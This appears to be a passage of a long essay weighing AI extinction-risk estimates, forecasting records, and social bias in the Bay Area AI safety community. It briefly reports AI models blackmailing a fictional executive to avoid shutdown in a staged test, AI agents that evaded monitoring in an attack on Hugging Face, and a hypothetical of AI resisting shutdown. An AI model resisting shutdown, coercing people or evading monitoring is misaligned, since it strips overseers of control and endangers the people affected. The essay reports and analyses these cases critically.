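These warnings were extreme even within the AI safety world, where most people still expected the worst dangers to be a few years away rather than a few months, Mother Jones reports. The warnings' agreement is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because they were not all independent. Christiano's September statement shows that he had other reasons, but the forecasters called METR's report their biggest single source, and Shlegeris was responding to the forecasters.

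### Did they change their minds too much?

Mowshowitz has long thought AI will probably kill everyone if companies build superintelligence soon, but he thought some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent. In *AI #194* he told readers to prepare for the world to go crazy in 2027, but also for things to look mostly normal in 2029.

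He was also surprised that METR's report had surprised anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, and an Anthropic document from about six weeks earlier had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Anyone who believed the companies should have had to adjust only slightly in November, but many specialists hadn't fully believed them. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

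Both companies have an interest in making their AI look powerful, so it was reasonable to wait for independent confirmation. But the report confirmed less than the three-year change in Lifland's forecast might suggest. It gave good evidence that Anthropic's scores were rising faster, weaker evidence that AI was the main cause, and very little evidence about whether AI could soon manage without any human researchers.

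The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected a much longer wait. The institute defined AGI as AI that outdoes a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In a survey in April and May 2026, the panel's median answer was an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrived by then, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

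That definition is more demanding than a superhuman AI researcher, which could be bad at law or accounting. But it is no more demanding than AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, and Kokotajlo's group gave that a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. So most of the two-decade gap must come from real disagreement. The panel answered before METR's report and the attack on Hugging Face, and the institute has since said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Correcting for that would make the panel's date earlier, but probably not as early as 2027.

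### OpenAI's figures and real work

OpenAI published its own data later in November, and they looked quite different from Anthropic's. On a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, according to Mother Jones, which described OpenAI's data as richer than the METR report's. OpenAI's researchers still found AI very useful, and many employees were using AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day.

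If AI had doubled the speed of research in general, a similar effect should have appeared at OpenAI, which also has some of the world's best models. Anthropic may have been behind and catching up, which Naam thinks explains much of its acceleration. That would fit METR's lower estimate of 1.4 when it included other developers. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to account for much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

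Other explanations are more favourable to the forecasters. Anthropic may have had better internal models in the autumn, or used them more effectively. OpenAI had also paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, which might have slowed its progress for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. The OpenAI figures weaken the case for a general doubling, but they do not show that METR was wrong about Anthropic.

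Naam mainly argues that tests make AI look far more capable than it is at real work. He compares forecasts based on METR's task lengths with data from OpenAI and Google about what their own employees ask AI to do. He finds that AI can complete real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80 percent reliability. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the AI's tools. Estimates based on test scores are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real tasks AI can complete by more than a hundredfold.

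Some of this gap was predictable. METR measures how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer, but an expert who already knows the software may finish up to ten times faster. Tests also favour tasks that a computer can mark automatically, while research is full of unclear goals and half-finished tools. But a factor of ten leaves much of Naam's gap unexplained.

Naam acknowledges that a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, which would take a little over two years if task lengths kept doubling every four months. His stronger evidence is that between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI could do at OpenAI grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict, so the gap was widening. But four months at one company is a short record, and employees may give AI harder tasks as it improves.

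Naam's figures are compatible with AI greatly speeding up research today. A researcher can save a lot of time by giving AI hundreds of 16-minute tasks, checking the results and redoing the one in five that fails. METR, too, found that AI was mostly assisting people at Anthropic. The figures are much harder to reconcile with AI replacing those people in 2027, because somebody still has to plan the months of work that include these short tasks. If OpenAI's 16-minute figure doubled every four months, it would reach only about two hours after a year.

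## How far can these probabilities be trusted?

By the end of 2027 we will know whether AI has replaced the human researchers at an AI company. We will never be able to test a 10 percent estimate of the chance of extinction in the same way. Humanity's survival wouldn't show that the estimate was wrong, since it implies a 90 percent chance of survival, and nobody would be alive to check it after an extinction.

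Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, conclude that governments should not rely on such figures at all. They republished the essay in September 2026, as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, because they thought p(doom) was driving public debate more than ever and the estimates were no more rigorous than before. They object to governments restricting people's freedom based on numbers that nobody can justify to those the restrictions would hurt, such as companies that depend on openly released AI models. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

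### Three ways to justify a probability

A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Extinction from AI has no good reference class. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, considers counting the deaths AI has caused so far and extending the trend. That would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's AI rather than the AI people are worried about.

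With a tested theory, people can estimate the probability of something that has never happened. No asteroid has ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer larger ones are. Physicists can estimate, partly from nuclear weapons tests, how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI progress and governments will interact. Carlsmith divided the question into six premises, but he still had to guess the probability of each.

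A forecaster can ask people to trust her judgment because she has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that someone who is excellent at calling elections would not convince us that aliens will land next year. They add that we can't tell from an ordinary track record whether a person exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other never goes below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the two give the same answer 99 percent of the time. Showing reliably which of them is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

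This example is correct but makes the problem look harder than it is. Someone could collect 500 separate events to which the second forecaster gave 1 percent. About five should happen if the forecaster is right, but almost certainly none would if each really had a one-in-a-million chance. So we can detect a habit of exaggerating small risks by testing a forecaster on enough unlikely events. We still couldn't be sure that the habit carried over to AI, which brings back the problem of the reference class.

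A single figure also doesn't show how someone arrived at it. Suppose a researcher thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and puts the risk at about 0.01 percent if it is easy and 10 percent if it is hard. Her overall estimate is about 5 percent, although she doesn't think the risk is close to 5 percent in either case. This is one reason why, as Axios notes, people in AI labs can use "10 percent" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The average is still the right number for many decisions, but people can easily mistake it for a measurement.

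### The case for using them anyway

People who defend these estimates reply that a government can't avoid taking a view of the risk, because if it does nothing, it is acting as though the danger is too small or too hard to reduce to justify action. They say that refusing to state a probability only hides that judgment from criticism. Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgments themselves when they remark that governments don't worry much about alien invasion, which has no reference class either, and when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader of their essay asked how they could know the effect of restrictions if the risk is so hard to estimate, and suggested that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

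They answer that only people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their position. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't reduce the risk.

Another reply is that an estimate of a risk doesn't have to be precise to justify precautions. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on their book's website, that even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough reason to shut down the whole field of AI. They don't think most people's figures are close to the truth, but they take them as a sign that experts see an emergency. Sarma and colleagues make the argument more calmly, pointing out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because the war is plausible and its consequences would be severe.

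A rough calculation shows that even a small probability of extinction can matter. American regulators value a statistical life at more than $10 million, so by their standard, cutting one person's risk of death by one in a thousand is worth more than $10,000. For 340 million Americans, that comes to at least $3.4 trillion. A policy that lowered the risk of extinction from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent would be worth that much even if we ignored everyone else and all future generations. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. Their objection applies to people who assign extinction a practically infinite cost, but this calculation uses only finite values.

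The calculation does assume that the policy works, and a p(doom) gives no information about that. Sarma and colleagues think this is partly why officials have made little use of forecasts, and they want forecasters to estimate how the danger would change under different policies. Such estimates need a baseline, which for an asteroid is what would happen if nobody intervened. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a product that people will buy.

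Officials can also assess the risk without relying on a single percentage. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert judgment may be the best evidence available, but argues that policymakers can ask experts for things other than probabilities. An expert could, for example, give a range and say which facts would move her to either end of it. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who have spent much of their careers criticising environmental alarm, recommends examining how a catastrophe could actually happen. They expect the new risks to look much more like old ones than people admit.

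The critics are right that nobody has validated any of these estimates, and a government that cited "10 percent" as an established fact would mislead the public. But their argument counts just as much against a confident figure of 0.01 percent.

### How the forecasters have done so far

The 2022 tournament included short-term questions about AI, and many of them now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the results in September 2025. The table shows the average probability each group had given to AI doing as well as it did by mid-2025.

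| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred. The superforecasters had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the specialists in 2030, but AI systems achieved it in July 2025. The specialists were more accurate on these questions, but the institute found no significant difference between the two groups when it included the tournament's questions on other subjects.

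Forecasters had made the same mistake before. In 2021, professional forecasters commissioned by the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt expected the best AI score on the MATH benchmark to be about 13 percent by June 2022, but it was 50 percent. AI researchers don't have a good general forecasting record either. Shendruk quotes Grace and her co-authors admitting that their survey respondents show signs of being inaccurate forecasters.

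*AI 2027* made the opposite mistake in the short run. In February 2026 its team graded the predictions for 2025 and found that the measurable ones were coming true at about 65 percent of the forecast speed, so six months of predicted progress was taking about nine. For example, the scenario had AI scoring 85 percent on a well-known programming test by the middle of 2025, but the best systems reached about 75 percent. The team judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. At 65 percent of the predicted speed, the superhuman programmers forecast for March 2027 would arrive about a year late. But by November 2026 the team thought Anthropic was ahead of the scenario, so the February grade was a poor guide to the following nine months.

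Some of the best-known sceptics have done worse. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses the Harvard psychologist of finding further gains in AI's intelligence implausible at each stage since GPT-2 in 2019. Alexander wrote this during a heated quarrel with Pinker. But an OpenAI employee who thinks the fear of self-improving AI has become extreme also concedes, in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, that people with this worldview have "gotten an awful lot about AI right so far".

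### What a good record on capabilities leaves open

An extinction forecast combines the chance that someone builds a sufficiently powerful system with the chance that it then kills everyone. Benchmark scores are evidence mainly about the first. Two forecasters could both predict every test result correctly and give superintelligence an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2050, yet one might put the chance that it would kill everyone at 2 percent and the other at 60 percent. Their overall estimates would be 1.6 and 48 percent, and no test score could show which is better.

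The record counts against people who were unworried because they expected AI progress to stall. It counts less against most of the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, who already expected very capable AI this century and were mainly wrong about how soon it would arrive.

Predictions about behaviour would be a better test, because they concern what a powerful system would do. The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence in favour of people who forecast that AI agents would evade monitoring to complete a task. But before a system that can break into a company's servers could exterminate humanity, several things would have to happen that have never happened, and nobody has a record of predicting them.

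Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of capabilities can be useful to governments if the question is clear and the answer has practical meaning. In 2024, more than 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus collectively gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast under that definition, but thought it was little evidence of whether AI could replace workers, let alone threaten humanity.

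### The coherence test

We can check whether a person changes their p(doom) consistently, even though we can't check it against the outcome. Whether they are a sceptic or a doomer, their current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold in the future.

Suppose a researcher puts the risk of extinction at 20 percent and expects results from a safety test next month. She thinks there is an even chance that the results will be alarming enough to raise her estimate to 35 percent. If they aren't, she must lower it to 5 percent, because her estimate today should equal the average of the two possible later ones. If she would stay at 20 percent after a reassuring result, that average is 27.5 percent, which should be her estimate today.

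People break this rule easily. In a 2023 essay on "predictable updating", Carlsmith noticed that danger from AI can seem abstract until a frightening system arrives. Someone who expects to meet such a system, and knows she will be much more frightened when she does, should be more worried already.

The rule allows a series of increases but limits how often they should occur. Someone who starts at 5 percent and reasons consistently has at most a one-in-eight chance of ever reaching 40 percent. If one person goes from 5 to 10, then 20, then 40, she may have received bad news. If most of a community does it, either the news was truly surprising or its members shared an error from the start. We can't tell which from the number of people who moved, because they all read the same news.

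*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum just over a year after its writer had published an estimate of 3.38 percent. Someone with consistent beliefs who starts at 3.38 percent should see no more than about a 19 percent chance of ever reaching 17.42, so a rise of this size is unusual but needs no special explanation. The decimal places are unjustified, since no evidence about AI is good enough to distinguish 17.42 percent from 17.

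To tell whether a changed estimate reflects new evidence or an earlier error, we can ask whether someone said in advance what would change her mind, and whether she lowered her estimate when it didn't happen. Kokotajlo's group does fairly well on its timelines, which it has moved in both directions. Its November 2026 revision was probably partly a response to new evidence and partly a correction to a model that had made such a speed-up look very unlikely.

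Public estimates can also look more one-sided than people's actual beliefs. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 1 percent and thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that she will see evidence this year that would raise her estimate to 10 percent. If she doesn't see it, her estimate should fall to about 0.5 percent. She would probably write about a rise to 10 percent, but few people announce a drop from 1 percent to 0.5 percent because expected evidence didn't appear.

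### Betting on the end of the world

Economists often distrust opinions that people won't bet on, but a bet on extinction doesn't work in the usual way. Nobody would be alive to collect on a contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out, so traders in a prediction market would price it close to zero even if they all expected to die.

Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect after winning. The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky partly solved this problem in 2017 with a bet that paid the pessimist first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030.

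The probability of doom implied by the bet depends heavily on interest rates, though the terms look like even odds. If Yudkowsky could invest the $100 at 2 percent a year above inflation, he would have about $129 by 2030, and the bet would break even at a 35 percent chance of doom. At 5 percent above inflation, he would have about $189, and the break-even chance would be about 6 percent. The bet is a loan that he has to repay only if the world survives. A doomer who can borrow more cheaply from a bank has no reason to bet, and an optimist has to trust that someone who expects to die soon will save enough to repay him.

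People have tried several substitutes:

- **Bets on earlier events.** Two people can bet on whether an AI system will copy itself and resist shutdown by 2030, since both will probably be around to settle up. The bet helps only if the event would change their estimates of extinction.
- **Reciprocal scoring.** This is the 2022 tournament's method of rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers. Researchers found that it worked as well as ordinary scoring when they tested it on forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that future participants could simply start from the medians that the last tournament published.
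- **Interest rates.** In a 2023 paper, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that people who expected either extinction or enormous wealth soon would save less, which would push up long-term interest rates. They took the low rates of the time as a sign that investors expected neither.

Interest rates have the advantage that investors lose money if they are wrong. But rates change for many other reasons, and investors who have never thought seriously about extinction can't reveal its probability through their trades.

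### How much precision a decision needs

*The AI Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, models the choice between growth and survival. In the simplest version, AI raises people's consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to use AI, and stopping ends both the growth and the danger.

Jones assumes that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. A 1 percent risk of death is therefore as bad for them as losing 6 percent of their consumption. That is less than the 10 percent they gain from AI, so they should start using it. As they get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with a further rise in consumption, and eventually the risk is no longer worth taking.

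The stopping point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In one version of the model, every doubling of consumption makes people better off by the same amount. In a more cautious version, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. The 1 percent row below is Jones's own example, and the other rows apply his formula to different risks.

| Yearly chance of extinction | Each doubling adds the same: years of AI use (total risk accepted) | Each doubling adds half as much: years of AI use (total risk accepted) |
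|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 (50%) | 11 (5%) |
| 1% | 40 (33%) | 4.5 (4%) |
| 1.5% | 7 (10%) | 1 (1%) |
| 2% | None | None |

In both versions, society should refuse to use AI if the yearly risk is above about 1.7 percent, which is the 10 percent growth rate divided by six. The model leaves out spending on AI safety, and it assumes that people can remove the danger by stopping. It also leaves out future generations, whose loss would make extinction worse. But Jones found that people should accept a much larger risk if AI also cured diseases, because they would then be trading one risk of death against another.

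We can compare the cutoff with estimates people have given. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent in ten years works out to slightly more than 1 percent a year. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent by 2100 is about 0.005 percent a year if spread evenly. At that level of risk, even under the cautious version of the model, society should use AI for more than fifty years, and for more than thirty if the risk were ten times higher. The difference between a true risk of 3 percent a year and one of 30 percent would not matter, since society should refuse to use AI in either case.

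So a government using this model would need an exact probability only if the risk was near the cutoff, as it is in Hubinger's estimate. But at a risk of 1 percent a year, one version of the model recommends 40 years of AI and the other recommends four and a half. That difference comes entirely from how much each version assumes people would value being very rich.

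## Does living and working together bias the community's estimates?

Nobody can check a p(doom) against the outcome, so it matters how a person arrived at it. Critics suspect that many doomers got theirs from their friends. The people who survey researchers, write forecasts and test AI models often know one another well, and some have lived together, dated or married.

In November 2023, Andrew Marantz of the New Yorker saw how opinions circulate at a dinner in Katja Grace's West Berkeley apartment. Her guests included a former OpenAI researcher and Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute. Grace and Rosenberg each head one of the field's main sources of estimates. One guest put his p(doom) well above 80 percent. The others didn't want to commit to a figure and deferred to Grace, who could only narrow hers to between 10 and 90 percent.

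Grace started AI Impacts with Paul Christiano, who was then her boyfriend, and two of their six roommates were among its first employees. Marantz describes friends who share group houses and sometimes raise and homeschool their children together. The same people meet at Lighthaven's conferences and argue on LessWrong. METR and the AI Futures Project, which relies heavily on METR's findings, work in the same office block.

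The community is open to strangers. In October 2026, organiser Dony Christie advertised a Sunday picnic in a San Francisco park. He chose the park because it lies between the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, and he hoped that people from the two companies might "meet at a park in between them and work out a deal". According to Marketplace, a couple of dozen people from start-ups, large technology companies, nonprofits and protest groups came during the afternoon.

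### Who joins and who stays

When Grace first visited San Francisco, in 2008, the person who picked her up from the airport tried to convince her that AI was the gravest threat to humanity. She wasn't sure, but she thought the idea was worth considering for a few weeks. She ended up living in a group house with part of the circle that became MIRI, whereas a visitor who found the idea silly would probably have gone home.

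People who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to join the community, which raises its average estimate even if everyone in it reasons well. This selection effect is the best documented of the possible biases, since safety specialists give much higher estimates in surveys than AI researchers in general. But people who think AI will probably kill everyone are also less likely to make a career of building it. Selection therefore affects both groups, and neither group's average is a neutral starting point.

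The forecaster Nuño Sempere, a critic within the community, argued in early 2023 that arguments go through a similar selection. A small, clever group had worked hard to find reasons to worry about AI, and no comparable group had worked as hard to find reasons not to. He thought anyone who put the chance of an AI catastrophe in our lifetimes at 70 or 80 percent was probably wrong.

One commenter, who considered the case for extremely high risk very strong, replied that critics might even have put in more effort, though shallower effort, of the sort that wins casual arguments at work. He also thought unequal effort mattered less in a field this old, because someone looking for the thousandth argument finds little that is new, and readers can judge the existing arguments for themselves.

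That answer is fair only if both sides are finding little that is new. If few people have looked hard for reasons to relax, good ones may exist that nobody has found. Sempere's complaint is weaker now than when he made it, because Narayanan, Kapoor and the founders of Mechanize have since published long arguments on the other side.

Sempere also noticed that people who move to the Bay Area often become more worried about AI, which he took as a sign of social pressure. But people may move because they are already becoming convinced, or they may hear better arguments once they arrive. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing people who moved with similar people who didn't.

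His most serious evidence was an insider's account of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that ran workshops on clear thinking. The insider wrote that one purpose of the early workshops, usually hidden, was to frighten people about AI and perhaps recruit them to projects like MIRI's. The commenter attended two workshops, in 2013 and 2018, and neither seemed dishonest to him. He had heard conflicting stories about the early days but found this one realistic.

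### One opinion, counted several times

Suppose a researcher who has studied the question for years puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 40 percent. Five of her friends would each have said 5 percent, but they respect her judgment and move halfway towards her figure, to 22.5. A newcomer who averages all six estimates gets about 25 percent. If the friends had given him their independent impressions, he would have got about 11. Her opinion accounts for more than half of his average, though he thinks he has consulted six people.

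This effect pulls estimates towards those of the most influential people. In Berkeley this usually raises them, though a respected sceptic would also lower them. The clearest recent case is METR's report on Anthropic, which Zvi Mowshowitz says moved many people towards shorter timelines at once.

People outside the Bay Area try to correct for this. In a reply to Sempere, someone at 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, lowered the estimates of worried experts to allow for the sorts of bias Sempere had described and ended up near 5 percent. The same reply noted a drawback of this method, since people who expect others to discount their figures have a reason to exaggerate them. Another commenter agreed that the incentive could exist but saw no sign of anyone acting on it.

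A third commenter hardly ever saw anyone give an estimate of 0.1 percent, so he suspected that people who say 5 percent often mean only that they can't rule out the danger.

### Status for alarm, and for the opposite

Sempere felt pressure in his own circle to treat Soares's criticism of Carlsmith's method as settled, but he wanted to give it only some weight. The commenter who had defended the community on other points agreed with Sempere on this one. He thought Soares's arguments were good but that it was too strong to say they had "debunked" Carlsmith's approach, and he praised Sempere for resisting if his friends were claiming that they had.

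Grace's weak guess is that people who think about AI risk have a related habit of treating any nonzero force as unlimited. In her account, they assume that some economic pressure to build AI agents will produce extremely capable ones almost at once, and they dismiss a regulation as worthless if it would miss some dangerous projects. A community that admires bold chains of reasoning would tend to reward this habit, which would push estimates up.

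Researchers can also get attention for alarming experiments. In May 2025 Anthropic gave AI models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut them down and was having an affair, and some of the models threatened to expose him. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, most news coverage did not make clear that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail. The researchers closed off the models' gentler options one by one, for example by adding to the prompt that the chief executive was on a plane and out of reach. The lead author, Aengus Lynch, said he had wanted a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible" to educate people.

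That July the UK's AI Security Institute complained that many such studies relied on anecdotes, had no control conditions and drew exaggerated conclusions. It compared them to 1970s research in which scientists, excited by the prospect of talking to apes, read too much into chimpanzees' signing. Researchers who run these tests answer that extreme cases help identify real dangers. Extreme cases do show what a model can do, but a reader who takes them as typical behaviour will overestimate the risk. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence, because nobody had arranged for the agents to attack a real company.

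Elsewhere in the Bay Area, people lose status for sounding alarmed about AI. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who interviews AI researchers off the record, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that "doomer" had become close to a slur in Silicon Valley. It suggests someone who would have blocked the Industrial Revolution. People there earn admiration by building something disruptive, and Sun thinks this keeps impressionable young engineers out of safety work. Technical safety research is less affected, partly because pioneers like Hinton have made it more respectable. An ambitious newcomer might therefore gain status by sounding worried at a Berkeley dinner but lose it at a start-up across the bay.

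### Money and careers

Money doesn't explain why most people join. At the picnic, Matthew Khoriaty said he had turned down a software job at Amazon that paid nearly $200,000 for a fellowship at an AI safety nonprofit that paid a third as much. But money could still affect what people think once they have joined. Someone whose salary depends on donors worried about extinction has a financial reason not to decide that the danger is small, and so do her colleagues. Employees with shares in an AI company have a financial reason to think the danger is manageable.

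The funders belong to the same social world. The Long Term Future Fund gives grants to people in this community. *Request for Feedback*, a draft of the fund's conflict-of-interest policy, proposed that relatively few conflicts should block a grant and that the fund should disclose the rest. But a fund member would have to withdraw from a decision about a current romantic or sexual partner, or a former one if the relationship had ended less than a year earlier.

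None of this shows that a grant or a salary has changed anyone's p(doom). That would be hard to show, because people who depend on such grants usually held their views before they applied.

### METR's ties to the companies it studies

These conflicts matter more when the public can't see the evidence and has to rely on someone's judgment. METR admits that the redactions in its November report force readers to trust it more than is ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

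METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano ran. It became independent in 2023 under Beth Barnes, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and its staff include other former employees of the leading AI companies, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*. Ajeya Cotra of METR is married to Christiano, who now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. METR acknowledged in May 2026 that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", Mother Jones reports. It also disclosed that one of the November report's co-authors had turned down a job that Anthropic offered during the project.

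METR has a number of safeguards:

- It takes no money from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, according to METR's website. It does use large amounts of free access to the companies' models.
- None of its employees owned shares in Anthropic at the time of the November report. Under a revised policy, anyone in the co-author's position would now have to withdraw from the project.
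- It sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality, partly to prevent leaks in conversation, as METR (2026) explains.

In October 2026 six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices, with roughly the same access as the company's own risk staff. The six can't see customer data and normally can't see the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can remove only material in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the company has removed too much, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

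The ties could bias METR in either direction. It needs the companies' cooperation, which gives it a reason to reassure the public, but many of its staff's friends fear AI, which might incline it towards alarm. A review it published in May 2026 is a useful test, because Anthropic had claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research.

That claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious faults in the survey. On the most important question, whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, the lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so an employee who thought it impossible and one who thought it 40 percent likely would have chosen the same answer. Five people at first gave a different answer, and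 Anthropic contacted them to ask what they meant. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

METR called the evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the model's months of public use. In this case, it neither protected Anthropic nor exaggerated the danger. But Anthropic could have vetoed publication at the time. It didn't, and it removed nothing, but authors may write more cautiously when they know a veto exists.

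In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass made a much stronger accusation in a post that drew nearly five million views. He claimed that Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports much of effective altruism, helps fund METR through foundations that benefit from his stake in Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* did not verify the claim, but it cites Forbes' reporting that Moskovitz and his wife moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle. Forbes put the donated stake at no more than 0.8 percent of the company, which could be worth over $7 billion. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the organisations Bass named, replied that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient Giving.

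METR's website doesn't list Coefficient Giving or Moskovitz's foundation as a donor, but it does list pooled funds and "many others", so the list doesn't rule out money from either. If Bass is right about the money, METR should disclose the connection. He would still have to show that the money affected METR's findings, and the May review is evidence against that.

### The community's defence

Rationalists have tried harder than most groups to guard against this sort of bias. They publish their probabilities, which lets critics catch them in contradictions, and they admire people who admit mistakes. Kokotajlo's group, for example, published the unflattering grades it gave its own forecasts for 2025. Grace and Rosenberg may belong to the same social circle, but the tournament that Rosenberg's institute ran produced one of the results doomers least welcomed, the superforecasters' estimate of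 0.38 percent.

Members of the community also criticise one another severely. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz recounts how Nathan Calvin attacked Anthropic over a bill it had drafted for Congress and asked what the company even was. Amodei replied publicly and at length. Mowshowitz welcomed the reply but still thought the company's efforts insufficient.

The commenter who answered Sempere agreed that social pressure distorts opinions among rationalists, but he thought it distorted them more in the rest of society, where people dismiss the idea that AI could cause human extinction because it sounds like science fiction. He had needed time, and friends willing to discuss the idea, before he could weigh the arguments properly. His view is plausible, since people in this circle took powerful AI seriously years before most experts did, though that doesn't make them right about extinction.

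Open disagreement is also a limited safeguard against bias, because people can argue fiercely without questioning the beliefs they share. At the picnic, one guest called safety an engineering problem, another wanted all development of advanced AI to stop, and a third wanted AI companies regulated like keepers of dangerous animals. But all three wanted AI development slowed, stopped or heavily regulated. This is unsurprising because the picnic was about slowing AI down, but people who spend most of their time at such gatherings may forget how many experts don't share that view.

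### Life with a high p(doom)

Some of Grace's friends gave away their savings, expecting that within a few years money would be useless or everyone would be dead. Others signed up to have their bodies frozen, hoping that someone could later upload their minds to computers. Grace was interested in this too, but put it off because of the paperwork.

Elliot Callender, the picnic guest who wants development to stop, spent more than a month protesting outside OpenAI and plans to do similar work for the rest of his life. He told Marketplace that he now crosses the road while cars are still coming, because saving ten seconds is worth a 1 in 100 million chance of being hit. His arithmetic is correct if his figure for the risk is right. Someone with 50 years left would lose about 16 seconds of life on average, more than the ten he saves, while someone with five years left would lose less than two.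 But he guessed the risk of stepping in front of traffic, and if he is wrong about AI, he is risking several decades of life. Another guest at the picnic was reconsidering whether to start a PhD.

On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and that people should help it die with more dignity, which he measured by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. On that scale, raising the chance of survival from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 counts for about as much as raising it from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. He was coy about whether he was joking, but he had been saying similar things in earnest. He didn't want people to give up, since that would earn no dignity, and he warned them against abandoning ordinary ethics for some desperate scheme.

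Many doomers have become more cheerful. The scornful blog post *the cozy catastrophists of cosplay doomerism* quotes at length from an Asterisk article in which doomers describe enjoying hot showers, escape rooms, good whiskey and heavy metal festivals while they can. One says he is no longer careful with money. Ben Woden, who manages operations for a nonprofit, intends to carry on with his job because he would "really prefer to die fighting".

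The blogger concludes that these people are performing a fear they don't feel. He argues that people who are really afraid do uncomfortable things, such as going to town meetings to oppose data centres. Khoriaty's pay cut and Callender's month of protest don't fit his conclusion. Calm doesn't prove insincerity either, since people can't stay terrified for years, and someone who expects to die soon has good reason to enjoy the time left. But comfortable people can hold an extreme belief without giving up much, so a stated p(doom) alone is weak evidence of what someone would sacrifice.

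### The comparison with religion

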